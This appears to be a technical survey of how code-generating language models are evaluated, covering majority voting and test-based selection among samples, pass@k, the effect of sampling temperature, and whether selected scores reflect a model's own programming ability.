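He and colleagues, who used no example tests, selected from 18 samples per problem on an earlier set of LiveCodeBench problems:

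| Model | One answer | Selected | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.9% | 54.4% | 13.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 29.4% | 38.9% | 9.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 64.6% | 73.2% | 8.6 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 47.4% | 54.4% | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 44.8% | 47.9% | 3.1 |
| GPT-5 nano | 88.5% | 91.2% | 2.7 |

The "one answer" baseline seems to be a single random sample at a temperature of 0.7. The paper doesn't describe it directly, but GPT-4.1 nano's baseline score matches its one-sample score in a test that varied the number of samples. In that test, four samples raised the score to 51.9%, eight to 53.8% and 18 to 54.4%, so most of the gain came from the first few samples.

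A baseline from one run can be misleading. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's baseline score was only 7.0%, the same as that of the version half its size, while the three selection methods that He and colleagues tried on it scored 22.6 to 26.2%. This resembles Flash Lite's result on HumanEval+, where a single answer failed on many problems the model could solve. The gain of up to 19 points probably has more to do with the baseline than with selection.

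Voting also scored below the baseline once in these tests. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a majority vote on model-written tests scored 45.5%, down from 47.4% with one answer. The method from He and colleagues, which finds inputs by running one of the programs and searching for those that reach new parts of its code, scored 54.0%. For the 14-billion-parameter version, the majority vote scored higher than their method, at 50.8% compared with 47.9%.

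### Olympiad problems, where the largest group was usually no help

*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of choosing which of a model's programs to submit, using the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The contest has six problems worth 100 points each, divided into subtasks. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem, and their best result on each subtask counts. For each subtask, the researchers drew 5,000 programs from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

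| How they chose the programs | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| At random | 300 |
| Longest reasoning first | 277 |
| Largest groups first | 300 |
| Groups whose outputs were most common | 314 |
| Groups ranked by a tournament | 447 |

Taking the largest groups first was no better than choosing at random. On problems this hard, only a small share of the programs are right, so the largest groups can easily be wrong. The groups were still useful. GenCluster, the researchers' full method, ranked them by a tournament with ten matches per group and scored 447, enough for a gold medal. The score was 406 when the researchers picked each group's representative at random instead of taking the program with the longest reasoning.

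These scores aren't comparable with pass@1, because the method had 50 attempts per problem and feedback from the contest's grader when a subtask was solved. There was also no greedy baseline. But the comparison between selection rules is fair, since they all used the same programs and the same number of submissions.

A model isn't always a good judge of its own programs. Cho and colleagues asked each of their seven models to pick the best of its ten samples in a single step, and the picks' mean score was less than one point above the average sample on both benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, Launer and colleagues found that their simple vote did at least as well as GenCluster. The tournament seems most useful when a capable model can recognise a correct answer that it rarely writes.

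None of these experiments covers repairs to whole software projects, as in SWE-bench. The results may not apply to such repairs, because a repair may change several files and there may be no single function to run on a list of inputs.

### What predicts the size of the gain

Consensus can only help on problems where the model writes both right and wrong programs, so its gain over the average sample can't exceed the gap between the average sample and the oracle. The next table divides the failures in these experiments into generation failures and selection failures.

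| Experiment | Samples | Generation failures | Selection failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT, code-cushman-001, HumanEval | 100 | 22.6% | 32.3% |
| Li and colleagues, vote, HumanEval+ | 50 | 23.8% | 26.7% |
| Li and colleagues, example tests and vote, HumanEval+ | 50 | 23.8% | 6.1% |
| Li and colleagues, vote, LiveCodeBench | 50 | 55.9% | 20.4% |
| Launer and colleagues, LiveCodeBench | 64 | 51.1% | 7.7% |
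| Cho and colleagues, HumanEval+ | 10 | 12.7% | 4.7% |
| Cho and colleagues, LiveCodeBench | 10 | 29.6% | 5.8% |
| Jiang and colleagues, HumanEval+ | 50 | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Jiang and colleagues, MBPP+ | 50 | 3.9% | 2.7% |

A better selection rule could have gained 20 points or more in the older experiments, but about two for the Gemini models. Chen, Zhang and colleagues examined the 53 selection failures in the first row and attributed about a fifth to causes such as ambiguous descriptions, missed special cases and missing import statements. In the rest, the model had misunderstood the problem, so it tended to repeat the mistake in both its programs and its tests.

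A model's starting score is only a rough guide to its gain from consensus. In He and colleagues' table, GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B started within three points of each other, but GPT-4.1 nano gained 7.0 points and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B gained 3.1. On a later set of LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-4.1 nano gained only 1.5 points, while GPT-5 nano, which started at 82.5%, gained 4.6. Very weak models can gain little because they write too few correct programs. On CodeContests problems without examples, CodeT raised code-davinci-002 from 0.7% to 2.1%.

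Voting also helps less when a model's samples become more alike. Launer and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to match its own consensus. Its average score rose from 30.8% to 36.9%, but its score with voting fell from 41.2% to 40.5%, so the gain from voting shrank from 10.4 points to 3.6. The oracle score also fell, from 48.9% to 45.0%.

To predict the gain over greedy decoding, we also need to know how the greedy answer compares with the average sample:

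$$\text{vote} - \text{greedy} = (\text{vote} - \text{average}) - (\text{greedy} - \text{average})$$

For CodeLlama-7B on HumanEval+, consensus beat the average sample by 19.3 points and greedy decoding beat it by 8.8, so consensus gained 10.5 points over greedy decoding. In Song and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-8B's greedy score was 26.7 points above its average sample, so a vote among those samples would have to gain 26.7 points to match it. If greedy decoding does unusually badly and scores below the average sample, as with Flash Lite on HumanEval+, even a useless selection rule appears to produce a large gain.

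Consensus is most likely to lose to greedy decoding when the model already solves nearly every problem, when its wrong programs agree with each other, or when the inputs are too poor to separate right programs from wrong ones. With CodeGen-Mono on HumanEval, consensus scored 2.4 points below greedy decoding because the model's trivial programs agreed with each other, even though 100 samples contained a correct program for 73.7% of the problems.

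## How temperature changes the result

In 2021, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for a Codex model depended on how many samples they drew. For a version with 679 million parameters, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. They explained that samples drawn at a higher temperature vary more, which helps when k is large because pass@k requires only one of the k samples to be right.

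This is still the usual explanation, but it's incomplete, because on any single problem the best temperature is the same for every k.

### A single problem has one best temperature

For a problem with single-sample success rate p, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. This rises whenever p rises, so the temperature with the highest p also has the highest pass@k. Jeong (2026), in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?*, credits this observation to Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025).

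If p is 0.30 at a temperature of 0.2 and 0.20 at 0.8, then pass@k with ten samples is 97.2% at the lower temperature and 89.3% at the higher one. The samples at 0.8 are probably more varied, but variety among wrong programs doesn't raise pass@k, and p already accounts for any variety that helps the model reach a correct program.

The best temperature for a whole benchmark can still change with k, because problems differ in their best temperatures and k changes how much each problem affects the average. The three Codex problems from the first section had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Suppose that a higher temperature changes these to 0.7, 0.15 and 0.01.

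| k | Lower temperature | Higher temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.8% | 28.7% |
| 10 | 63.1% | 63.3% |
| 100 | 79.8% | 87.8% |

The higher temperature lowers p on two of the three problems and doubles it on the hardest. At k = 100 the decreases make almost no difference, because the model still solves both of those problems almost every time. The doubling raises pass@100 on the hardest problem from 39.4% to 63.4%.

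### When the best temperature rises with k, and when it falls

Jeong works through an example with equal numbers of easy and hard problems. The temperature, t, runs on a scale from 0 to 1, and the success rates are

$$p_{\text{easy}} = 0.60 - 0.30t \qquad p_{\text{hard}} = 0.25 + 0.15t$$

With one sample per problem, the average success rate is 0.425 − 0.075t, so the best t is 0. With k samples, the share of problems left unsolved is

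$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.40 + 0.30t)^k + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.75 - 0.15t)^k$$

To find the minimum, we set the derivative to zero, which gives

$$\left(\frac{0.75 - 0.15t}{0.40 + 0.30t}\right)^{k-1} = 2$$

At k = 2 the solution is slightly below zero, so the best allowed t is still 0. After that it rises.

| k | Best t | Pass@k at t = 0 | Pass@k at best t | Pass@k at t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42.5% | 42.5% | 35.0% |
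| 3 | 0.32 | 75.7% | 76.6% | 72.1% |
| 5 | 0.54 | 87.6% | 90.5% | 87.7% |
| 10 | 0.67 | 97.2% | 99.0% | 98.3% |

With ten samples at t = 0, the model fails on 0.01% of the easy problems and 5.6% of the hard ones. Raising the temperature lowers p on the easy problems, but the chance that at least one of ten samples succeeds falls much less. As k grows, the best t approaches 7/9, or about 0.78, where both groups have the same success rate.

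Jeong proves that the best temperature never falls as k grows if two conditions hold. First, a small increase in temperature must raise p by the largest percentage on the problems where p is currently lowest. (If it lowers p everywhere, it must lower it by the smallest percentage on those problems.) Second, for every k, the benchmark's pass@k must have a single peak as the temperature rises.

The proof looks at how pass@k responds to a small change in temperature. The slope is the average over problems of

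$$k\,p\,(1-p)^{k-1} \times \frac{1}{p}\frac{dp}{dT}$$

The first factor is the weight given to the second, which is the proportional change in p. Adding a sample multiplies each problem's weight by 1 − p, apart from a constant factor shared by all problems, so the weight shifts towards problems with low p. If those problems benefit most from a higher temperature, any temperature increase that improves the result with k samples also improves it with k + 1.

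There is some reason to expect real models to meet the first condition. Jeong considers a simplified case in which temperature applies to whole programs instead of tokens. If each program's score is the logarithm of its probability at T = 1, then

$$\frac{1}{p}\frac{dp}{dT} = \frac{\text{average score of all programs} - \text{average score of right programs}}{T^2}$$

Raising the temperature therefore helps when right programs are less probable than the model's typical output. In the running example, the average score at T = 1 is −1.08 for all programs and −1.19 for the right ones, so p rises with temperature. If program A were the only right one, p would fall as temperature rises. On hard problems, the right programs may be more likely to be ones that the model rarely writes.

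The best temperature can also fall as the number of samples, k, grows. Suppose that at temperature t, 20% of the problems have a success rate of 0.70 − 0.60t and the other 80% have 0.20 + 0.60t. With one sample, the best t is 1, because most problems gain from a higher temperature. But at t = 1 the smaller group's success rate is only 0.10, so with more samples, most of the remaining failures are in that group. A lower temperature then gives a better overall result because it helps those problems. The best t is 0.97 at k = 2 and 0.72 at k = 3, and it approaches 0.42 as k increases further.

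### How success on real problems varies with temperature

Jeong's paper is purely theoretical. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured the success rates of real models on individual problems. They tested four open models on LiveCodeBench, on a set of maths problems and on multiple-choice questions about what characters in a story believe. They typically drew 1,500 samples per problem at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, but about 10,000 per temperature for some of the harder coding problems. The experiments took about 14,000 GPU hours.

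Nearly every problem followed one of two curves. If greedy decoding solves the problem, p starts at 1 at temperature zero and falls as the temperature rises. If greedy decoding fails, p starts at 0, rises to a peak and then falls.

These are the only two possible shapes if each curve has a single peak. At temperature zero the model always gives the same answer (apart from rounding effects), so p must be 0 or 1. At a very high temperature it writes nonsense, so p is close to 0. Orly and colleagues required their fitted curves to have one peak, so the fits are not evidence that the true curves have only one. They report that few raw measurements departed from the pattern, and that sampling error could explain most of those that did.

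The running example starts like the second kind of curve. The probability of the right behaviour is 0% at temperature zero, 42% at 0.25, 54% at 0.5 and 60% at 1. The curve has no peak because the example has only three tokens, whereas a real vocabulary contains thousands of bad tokens that gain probability as the temperature rises.

Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, studied what happens when the temperature gets too high. As they raised the temperature, the model's entropy, which is its average uncertainty about the next token, rose slowly at first and then jumped. Some increase is automatic, because a higher temperature flattens the probabilities. To measure that part alone, they forced the model to follow its greedy text at the same temperatures, and the entropy stayed low. The jump must therefore come from changes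 in the text itself. They attribute it to errors building up, because one bad token makes further bad tokens more likely.

On LiveCodeBench, the best single temperature for each number of samples was:

| Model | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 256 | k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

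Mistral 7B shows the same pattern as Codex, and Qwen3-8B mostly does too. The other two models have about the same best temperature throughout, though the result for Qwen3-0.6B is based on only 85 problems. The small reversals in the table mean little. For example, GPT-OSS 20B's pass@16 was 79.6% at a temperature of 0.8 and 79.4% at 0.9.

A poor choice of temperature can be expensive when k is large. At 0.3, Mistral 7B had a pass@1 of 18.6% and a pass@512 of 66.0%. At 1.0, its pass@1 was lower, at 14.3%, but its pass@512 was 89.1%. (These percentages look high for such a small model because Orly and colleagues excluded problems that it solved less than 0.1% of the time even at its best temperature. Only 359 of the 975 problems remained.)

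### Which problems matter at each k

The best temperature for k samples depends mostly on the problems that take about k attempts to solve. With 100 samples, suppose that a change in temperature raises p by a tenth on every problem:

| Original p | Pass@100 before | Pass@100 after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 63.4% | 66.9% |
| 0.0001 | 1.0% | 1.1% |

The first problem was already solved, and the last remains almost hopeless. Only the middle one changes much.

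Orly and colleagues define a problem's hardness, H, as the number of samples needed for a 63% chance of solving it, which is about 1/p when p is small. They show that the gain from one more sample is largest when H = k. As a share of that maximum, the gain is

$$\alpha e^{1-\alpha}, \quad \text{where } \alpha = k/H$$

Temperature affects the score by changing p. For small p, the same formula describes the effect of a small percentage change in p. This effect stays above 37% of its maximum when α is between about 0.16 and 3.15. With 100 samples, that range covers problems with a hardness between about 32 and 625.

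As a result, a temperature chosen on one set of problems should also work on a set with a different mix of difficulty, if k stays the same. Orly and colleagues tested this by giving random extra weight to problems of some difficulties, choosing the best temperatures for the reweighted set, and scoring those temperatures on the original set. The share of choices that lost less than a tenth of the score was 99% with moderate reweighting and about 90% with the strongest.

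Harder coding problems also tended to have higher best temperatures in all four models, once the researchers set aside the many problems whose best temperature was very close to zero. On those problems, the model needs only a little randomness to avoid its wrong greedy answer. The increase is slight, and the trend reversed for Qwen3-8B on the maths problems, where the average best temperature fell from 1.14 for the easiest problems to 0.99 for the hardest.

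### Mixing temperatures

If problems have different best temperatures, it seems sensible to draw some samples at each of several temperatures. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) proposed spreading the samples evenly over a range. Orly and colleagues compared this with the best single temperature and with the best possible mix of temperatures, which they calculated from the measured success rates.

The best mix scored about 10% higher than any one temperature kept fixed for every k, at least for some values of k. That advantage almost disappears if the single temperature can change with k. These are the results for Mistral 7B on LiveCodeBench:

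| k | Even spread | Best single temperature | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 41.9% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| 128 | 67.8% | 74.4% | 74.4% |
| 512 | 83.3% | 89.1% | 89.1% |

Spreading samples evenly across temperatures wastes some of them on temperatures that are far too high. At 2.0, Mistral's pass@512 was only 4.4%. Spreading is still safer than using a single badly chosen temperature, since using only 0.1 gave a pass@512 of 37.3%.

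Mixing temperatures gains so little because it divides the samples. Suppose two problems each have a success rate of 0.02 per sample at their own best temperature and almost 0 at the other problem's best temperature. With 50 samples at each temperature, the model has a 63.6% chance of solving each problem. If a temperature in between gives both problems a success rate of 0.012, then 100 samples there raise the chance to 70.1%. If the rate there is 0.008, the chance is 55.2%, and mixing is better.

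Mixing temperatures helps only if every compromise temperature gives a success rate below about half the peak. Orly and colleagues found that problems of similar difficulty usually share a temperature that keeps the success rate above that level. Problems of very different difficulty share fewer good temperatures, but for any given k, only one group, the easier or the harder, has much effect on the score.

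### Temperature and voting

Temperature can change which behaviour wins in consensus selection. The next table shows the chance that a vote picks a correct program in the running example, with ties broken at random.

| Temperature | Share of right samples | 25 votes | 100 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 85% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 64% | 77% |
| 0.25 | 42% | 22% | 6% |

Below a temperature of about 0.38, program A has more than half of the probability, and adding votes makes the result worse. Pass@k hardly changes. Even at a temperature of 0.25, the chance that at least one of 25 samples is right is above 99.99%.

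A lower temperature can also help the right program win the vote. If A is the right program and B and C share a wrong behaviour, A's share of the vote is only 40% at T = 1 but 58% at T = 0.25. In general, a high temperature favours behaviours that the model can implement in many ways, and a low one favours behaviours with a single very probable program.

With voting, a single problem no longer has one best temperature, because the result depends on how the wrong programs are distributed as well as on p. Suppose that at a low temperature, 45% of samples are right and 50% share one mistake. At a higher temperature, 40% are right, and no single mistake accounts for more than 25%. One sample is more likely to be right at the low temperature, but a vote over enough samples almost always fails there and almost always succeeds at the higher temperature.

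Early papers on consensus gave conflicting advice about temperature. Shi and colleagues recommended temperatures below 0.5 for MBR-Exec. With 25 samples per problem, every selection method they tried got rapidly worse on MBPP and Spider as the temperature approached 1. Chen, Zhang and colleagues chose 0.8 for CodeT, after a test on HumanEval in which higher temperatures improved both pass@100 and the score of the selected program.

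The two methods differ in ways that could explain this. CodeT used 100 samples and a top-p threshold of 0.95, which removes the least likely tokens. It also gives credit for passing generated tests, so it relies less on the size of the largest group and can select a correct program that is uncommon. Chen, Zhang and colleagues further reduced the effect of group size by replacing the number of programs in a group with its square root, so that a group of 25 counts only five times as much as a single program.

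The same temperature also produces much more variety in some models than in others. At 0.8, the 100 programs from code-cushman-001, the Codex model in that test, formed an average of 27 groups per problem, and the top-ranked group contained about ten programs. Jiang and colleagues also used 0.8 for their Gemini models, whose 50 programs formed fewer than two groups on average.

Du and colleagues tested temperature more systematically, but their voting experiments used maths problems. They tested 13 models on each of two benchmarks, with four models in common. On 200 problems from MATH, they took a majority vote on the final answer. On 100 problems from MBPP, they checked the samples with the benchmark's own tests, so the score is pass@k. This table shows how many points the models lost on average, with 128 samples on each benchmark, when they all used the same temperature instead of each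 using its own best one.

| Temperature | Voting on MATH | Pass@128 on MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.6 | 22.5 |
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 10.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| 1.1 | 7.2 | 4.2 |

Voting did best at temperatures of 0.5 to 0.7, and pass@128 at 0.7 to 0.9. The columns also differ in the task and in most of the models, so the selection method may not explain the whole difference. But when Du and colleagues compared the two selection methods on MATH alone, they settled on a temperature 0.1 higher for a perfect judge than for a vote. With a perfect judge, one right answer is enough, so worse samples do less harm.

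The best temperature also depended on the number of votes. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on MATH, low temperatures were better with few votes and higher ones with more, though the best range changed slowly beyond 32 votes.

Training also had a large effect on which temperatures worked well. A base Mistral 7B model stayed within two points of its best voting score only at temperatures between 0.3 and 0.7, while a version trained on maths problems did so from 0.5 to 1.5. Du and colleagues suggest 0.5 to 0.7 for general-purpose models and 0.9 to 1.1 for models trained on the task.

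One proposed method chooses a temperature without using any correct answers. It raises the temperature until the entropy starts to rise sharply, then adds 0.1 if a perfect judge will make the selection. On average, this scored 0.3 points below each model's best temperature on MATH and 0.6 points below it on MBPP. The best fixed temperature lost slightly more on both benchmarks.

### Varying the prompt instead

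Shi and colleagues generated greedy answers to 25 prompts, each with its own three worked examples, and chose among them by vote. This did nearly as well as voting among randomly sampled answers. On MBPP, the greedy vote scored 56.0%, compared with 58.2% for sampling at a temperature of 0.3. On NL2Bash, a set of Bash tasks, the two methods scored 58.4 and 58.5 for similarity to a reference command.

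Both votes in this comparison used varied prompts, so the programs would have differed even without random sampling, which added 2.2 points on MBPP. Shi and colleagues normally combined samples from five prompts, which may also help explain why they preferred low temperatures.

Temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens at a given step, so in the running example A stays ahead of B at every setting. A different prompt changes the scores themselves and could put B first. If a model misreads a problem because of how the prompt presents it, a new prompt might correct the mistake, while a higher temperature would mostly produce more versions of the same misreading.

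The choice of prompts also affected the results. When Shi and colleagues put all 15 of their worked examples into every prompt and varied only the order, the selected programs were clearly worse on both MBPP and NL2Bash than when they used different groups of three. Varying the prompts is also possible with models whose providers don't let users set the temperature.

### How much temperature matters for recent models

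For several recent models, the average score changes little over the usual range of temperatures. In Orly and colleagues' tests on LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B's pass@1 was 58.5% at a temperature of 0.1 and 57.3% at 1.0. GPT-OSS 20B scored between 38.9% and 40.8% at temperatures from 0.5 to 1.0, then fell to 36.0% at 1.2 and 21.4% at 1.5. Roush and colleagues' results for Qwen3.8-27B, which reasons at length before answering, were similarly stable up to a temperature of 1.

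Temperature can change the samples a lot while barely changing their average accuracy. When the temperature rose from 0.1 to 1.0, Qwen3-8B's pass@1 fell by about one point, but its pass@48 rose from 70.6% to 85.6%. At 0.1, the model tends to repeat the same right or wrong answer to each problem. At 1.0, it gets a similar number of samples right, but they are spread over more problems. Either setting works for someone who needs one answer, but 1.0 is better for selecting among 48.

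There is less evidence for large reasoning models, partly because benchmark builders usually test at a single temperature. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) translated LiveCodeBench's tasks into 12 programming languages and tested 24 models, many of them reasoning models. Its main results average ten runs at a temperature of 0.2, well below the 0.6 to 1 that developers usually recommend for reasoning models. *3DCodeBench* (Gao and colleagues) used 0.7 wherever possible. Scores at one temperature can't show how much a model's performance varies with temperature, and a setting of 0.2 could disadvantage models that loop at low temperatures.

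In the Multi-LCB results for Python problems, raising reasoning effort from low to medium at the same temperature increased GPT-OSS 20B's score from 46.2% to 63.6% and the larger GPT-OSS 120B's from 56.0% to 71.1%. In Orly and colleagues' tests, changing the temperature between 0.2 and 1.1 moved GPT-OSS 20B's pass@1 by less than five points. The two studies used different problems, but the difference between the two effects is large enough to suggest that reasoning effort affects this model's single-answer score more than temperature does.

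## Whether a selected score is the model's own ability

People who disagree about a model's ability often mean different things by "the model can solve this problem". They may mean that a realistic number of samples will include a correct program, that the model produces a correct program when combined with a stated procedure for sampling and choosing, or that someone who asks once, at the usual settings, gets a correct program.

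The next table matches each claim with the score that supports it. The last two columns give that score, with 100 samples at a temperature of 1, for the running example and for the earlier problem where the model writes a correct program 35% of the time and makes one particular mistake 45% of the time.

| Claim | Supporting score | Running example | Shared mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct program is within reach | pass@k, with k and the temperature stated | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
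| The model and a stated procedure deliver one | score after selection | 98% | 13% |
| One ordinary use gives one | average sample at the user's settings | 60% | 35% |

A greedy score supports the claim about ordinary use only if users decode greedily. In the running example it would be 0.

A model with a high average score can generate correct programs, but so can some models with a low average. Neither a high average nor the ability to generate correct programs guarantees that the user receives one, because a vote among samples can discard a correct program that a single sample would have given the user.

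### The case that selection overstates ability

The most obvious complaint is that pass@k checks samples against tests that already contain the right outputs, so the score seems to reflect information from the tests as well as the model's own ability.

However, the judge only chooses among programs the model has written. Choosing one of k programs conveys at most $\log_2 k$ bits of information, or 6.6 bits for 100 samples. By comparison, the line `return [x + 1 for x in l]` solves the Codex problem of adding 1 to every number in a list. If each of its 25 characters could be any of the 95 printable characters, specifying the line takes 6.6 bits per character, or 164 bits in total. On this rough count, the judge supplies about one character's worth of information and the model supplies the other 24.

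The complaint is still fair against anyone who reads pass@k as a measure of delivery. It doesn't apply to consensus selection without example tests.

Another objection is that a model can pass simply because we draw enough samples. Dragoi and colleagues point out that pass@k approaches 100% as k grows whenever p, the probability that a sample is correct, is above zero. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, concede that even picking tokens uniformly at random would produce a correct answer after an astronomical number of tries. A typist hitting keys at random would reach a pass@k of 100% on every benchmark given unlimited attempts, and nobody would call that an ability to program.

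But the number of attempts matters. The chance that 25 random characters match the list solution is $95^{-25}$, or less than 1 in 10⁴⁹. A typist making a billion random attempts per second since the Big Bang would have made about 4 × 10²⁶, and the chance of even one success would be below 1 in 10²². If a million other programs of the same length also worked, the chance would still be below 1 in 10¹⁶. Codex solved the list problem on 90% of its tries. It solved the string-decoding problem on 1 try in 200, which is poor for a programmer but far better than random typing.

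Pass@k is at most k × p, where p is the chance that a single sample passes. A pass@k of 50% with 10,000 samples therefore requires a p of at least 1 in 20,000, far higher than random typing can reach. The objection that random typing would eventually pass too is correct with unlimited samples, but it fails at any k that researchers use, unless the tests are easy to pass by luck.

Luck is a bigger problem when the output is just yes or no. LiveCodeBench problems had an average of 17 tests in the benchmark's first year. If a wrong rule has an independent 50% chance of getting each test right, it has a 1 in 131,072 chance of passing all 17. The chance that at least one such rule passes is below 0.1% among 100 rules, but about 7% among 10,000.

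Guessing is even easier in maths. Dragoi and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on probability questions whose answers had only 30 different values across the test set. The model reached a pass@k of 100% with 8,192 samples. Someone guessing at random among those 30 values would have a 97% chance of getting any given question right within 100 tries.

A further objection is that some of a consensus score is due to the Python interpreter and the list of inputs, which aren't part of the model. If the random typist replaced the model, the same interpreter and inputs would score zero. When Jiang and colleagues replaced good inputs with poor ones, Gemini 3 Flash's score after voting fell by about ten points. The score depends on both the model and the selector, and there's no sensible way to divide it between them. It measures the combination, so anyone quoting it has to name the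 model, the interpreter and the inputs.

A person who asks a chatbot for a function gets one program, so a score based on selecting from 50 programs describes something that person never experiences. This is a good argument for reporting the average score across samples, but not for reporting greedy scores, because many users get a random sample. The argument also depends on the product. A coding tool could draw ten programs, run them and show the user one, in which case the selected score would describe ordinary use. The remaining objection would be that generating ten programs takes about ten times as much computing as generating one.

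### The case that selection reveals ability

A model supplies only token scores, so always picking the top token is just one of many rules for turning them into a program. A participant in the forum discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* makes this argument bluntly, pointing out that with the temperature at 0 and an unlucky prompt, GPT-3 will give the wrong answer every time, even if sampling and ranking would find the right one almost every time. The participant adds that some widely shared examples of GPT-3's failures came about this way.

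Another participant replies that ranking several samples means testing a different algorithm, so different results are unsurprising. Both are right. If greedy decoding has no special standing, neither does a vote among 50 samples. Greedy decoding takes little compute and is easy to describe, so it is a convenient reference point, but it isn't a more direct measure of ability.

The discussion began with the opposite worry, that people were retrying GPT-3 until it gave a good reply and then sharing only that one. This is oracle selection with a person as the judge. Nobody can estimate p without knowing how many replies were discarded. Someone in the thread suggested saving the rejected replies too, so readers could see how good the generator was on its own.

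The best argument that selection reveals the model's own ability comes from voting without access to the right answers. Voting can only select programs the model wrote. If it selects correct programs more often than a random pick would, the information behind those choices probably came from the samples.

A benchmark's test inputs and example tests can also help a vote. So can the interpreter, because running the programs shows what each one does, which the model may not be able to work out. In Cho and colleagues' tests, a vote chose better among a model's samples than the model itself did. So the samples can contain information that the model can't use when asked directly, and a vote that extracts it shows what the samples contain more than what the model can do unaided.

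Another argument for treating a selected score as the model's own ability is based on probability. In the running example, the model gives most of its probability to the right behaviour, so it seems unreasonable to say that it can't solve the problem just because greedy decoding picks program A. That majority disappears at low temperatures, but T = 1 has the best claim to be the model's own distribution, because initial training on text adjusts the probabilities at that temperature to fit the data.

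Even at T = 1, these probabilities describe how likely the model is to generate a given text, not its estimate of the chance that the program works. The model may give a high probability to a bug that is common in its training data, even if it could identify that bug when asked to review the code.

### When most samples make the same mistake

On the shared-mistake problem, a vote scores lower than a single sample, and adding samples lowers its score further. This doesn't fit the view that selection always overstates ability, because the vote would then score at least as high as a single sample. It doesn't fit the view that selection reveals what the model can do either, because the vote would then show that the model can't solve the problem, even though a single sample is correct more than a third of the time.

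Now suppose the problem statement includes one worked example, which correct programs pass and programs with the shared mistake fail. Discarding the programs that fail the example removes the 45% of samples with the mistake. The remaining errors are all different, so the correct programs form the largest group. With 400 samples, the chance of submitting a correct program rises from 1% to almost 100%.

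The model and its p are the same in both versions. The example ruled out 45% of the samples, or about 0.9 bits of information, much less than the 6.6 bits needed to pick one program out of 100. A selector can therefore decide the result with very little information. This weakens the earlier defence of pass@k, which relied on the judge contributing little.

If every sample makes the same mistake, greedy decoding, the average, the vote and pass@k all score zero. None of these scores can show whether the model lacks the necessary knowledge or misread the question, but trying a differently worded prompt might.

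### What counts as a capability

Linguists and cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. A good programmer may write a bad function when tired. If we treat a model's decoding settings like tiredness, a failure under greedy decoding is one of performance, and the model may still be competent.

One simple definition is that a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under some set of conditions, including the prompts, sampling, tools and selection used to elicit the performance. On this definition, sampling can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one, because an untried prompt might work. We can still test for absence under fixed conditions. If 200 samples contain no correct program, we can be 95% confident that the probability of a sample being correct is below 1.5% for that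 prompt and temperature.

As it stands, the definition is too generous. If the prompt contains a correct program, almost any model can succeed by copying it. A model may also have memorised a published solution. Philosophers have a similar problem with human abilities, and a traditional answer is that people can do whatever they would succeed at if they tried. We can borrow this idea without settling whether models try to do things, by counting a success only if working on the task is the best explanation of the output.

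One test is to change the problem. Suppose the task is to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list. If we ask for the even numbers at odd positions instead, the program's behaviour should change to match, but it should stay the same if we only reword the original request. A model that reproduces a memorised solution will probably fail when the task changes. So will a rule that passed a set of yes-or-no tests by luck, because nothing connects it to the new problem.

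This test applies equally to greedy and selected answers, because a greedy answer can be a recitation and a program that turns up once in 10,000 samples can be a real attempt at the task.

The word "reliably" in the definition is harder to apply. Codex decodes the string once in 200 tries, which isn't reliable. With 1,000 tries and a good set of tests, it succeeds 99.3% of the time. Whether Codex itself has the capability depends on whether the tests and extra tries count as conditions the model runs under or as parts of a larger system.

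The boundary between a model and the procedure used to sample from it is partly a convention. Researchers usually identify a model by its architecture and trained parameters and treat sampling as a test condition, so they can compare sampling methods on one model. When an elaborate procedure writes tests, repairs programs and runs a tournament, it's clearer to name the whole system and attribute the score to it.

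How reliable a model must be also depends on the purpose of the evaluation. One success in 200 attempts is useless to someone choosing a coding assistant, but it may be enough to worry someone assessing whether the model could help an attacker who can easily check every attempt.

Comparing models under identical settings can be unfair because the settings can handicap one model more than another, as greedy decoding does with models that get stuck in loops. Letting each model use its best settings avoids this, but the comparison is fair only if all the models get the same number of samples and the same outside information.

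### Training a model on its own votes

Training can teach a model to produce on a single try the kind of answer that a selection procedure finds among many, so it offers some evidence about whether the model already had the ability. Launer and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on its own votes. For each LiveCodeBench problem, the model wrote 32 or 128 programs, and a vote produced a list of target outputs. Programs that matched the whole list earned a reward of 1, and the others earned 0. Reinforcement learning then made the rewarded kinds of program more likely. The model never received the correct outputs, although the votes used the benchmark's own test inputs.

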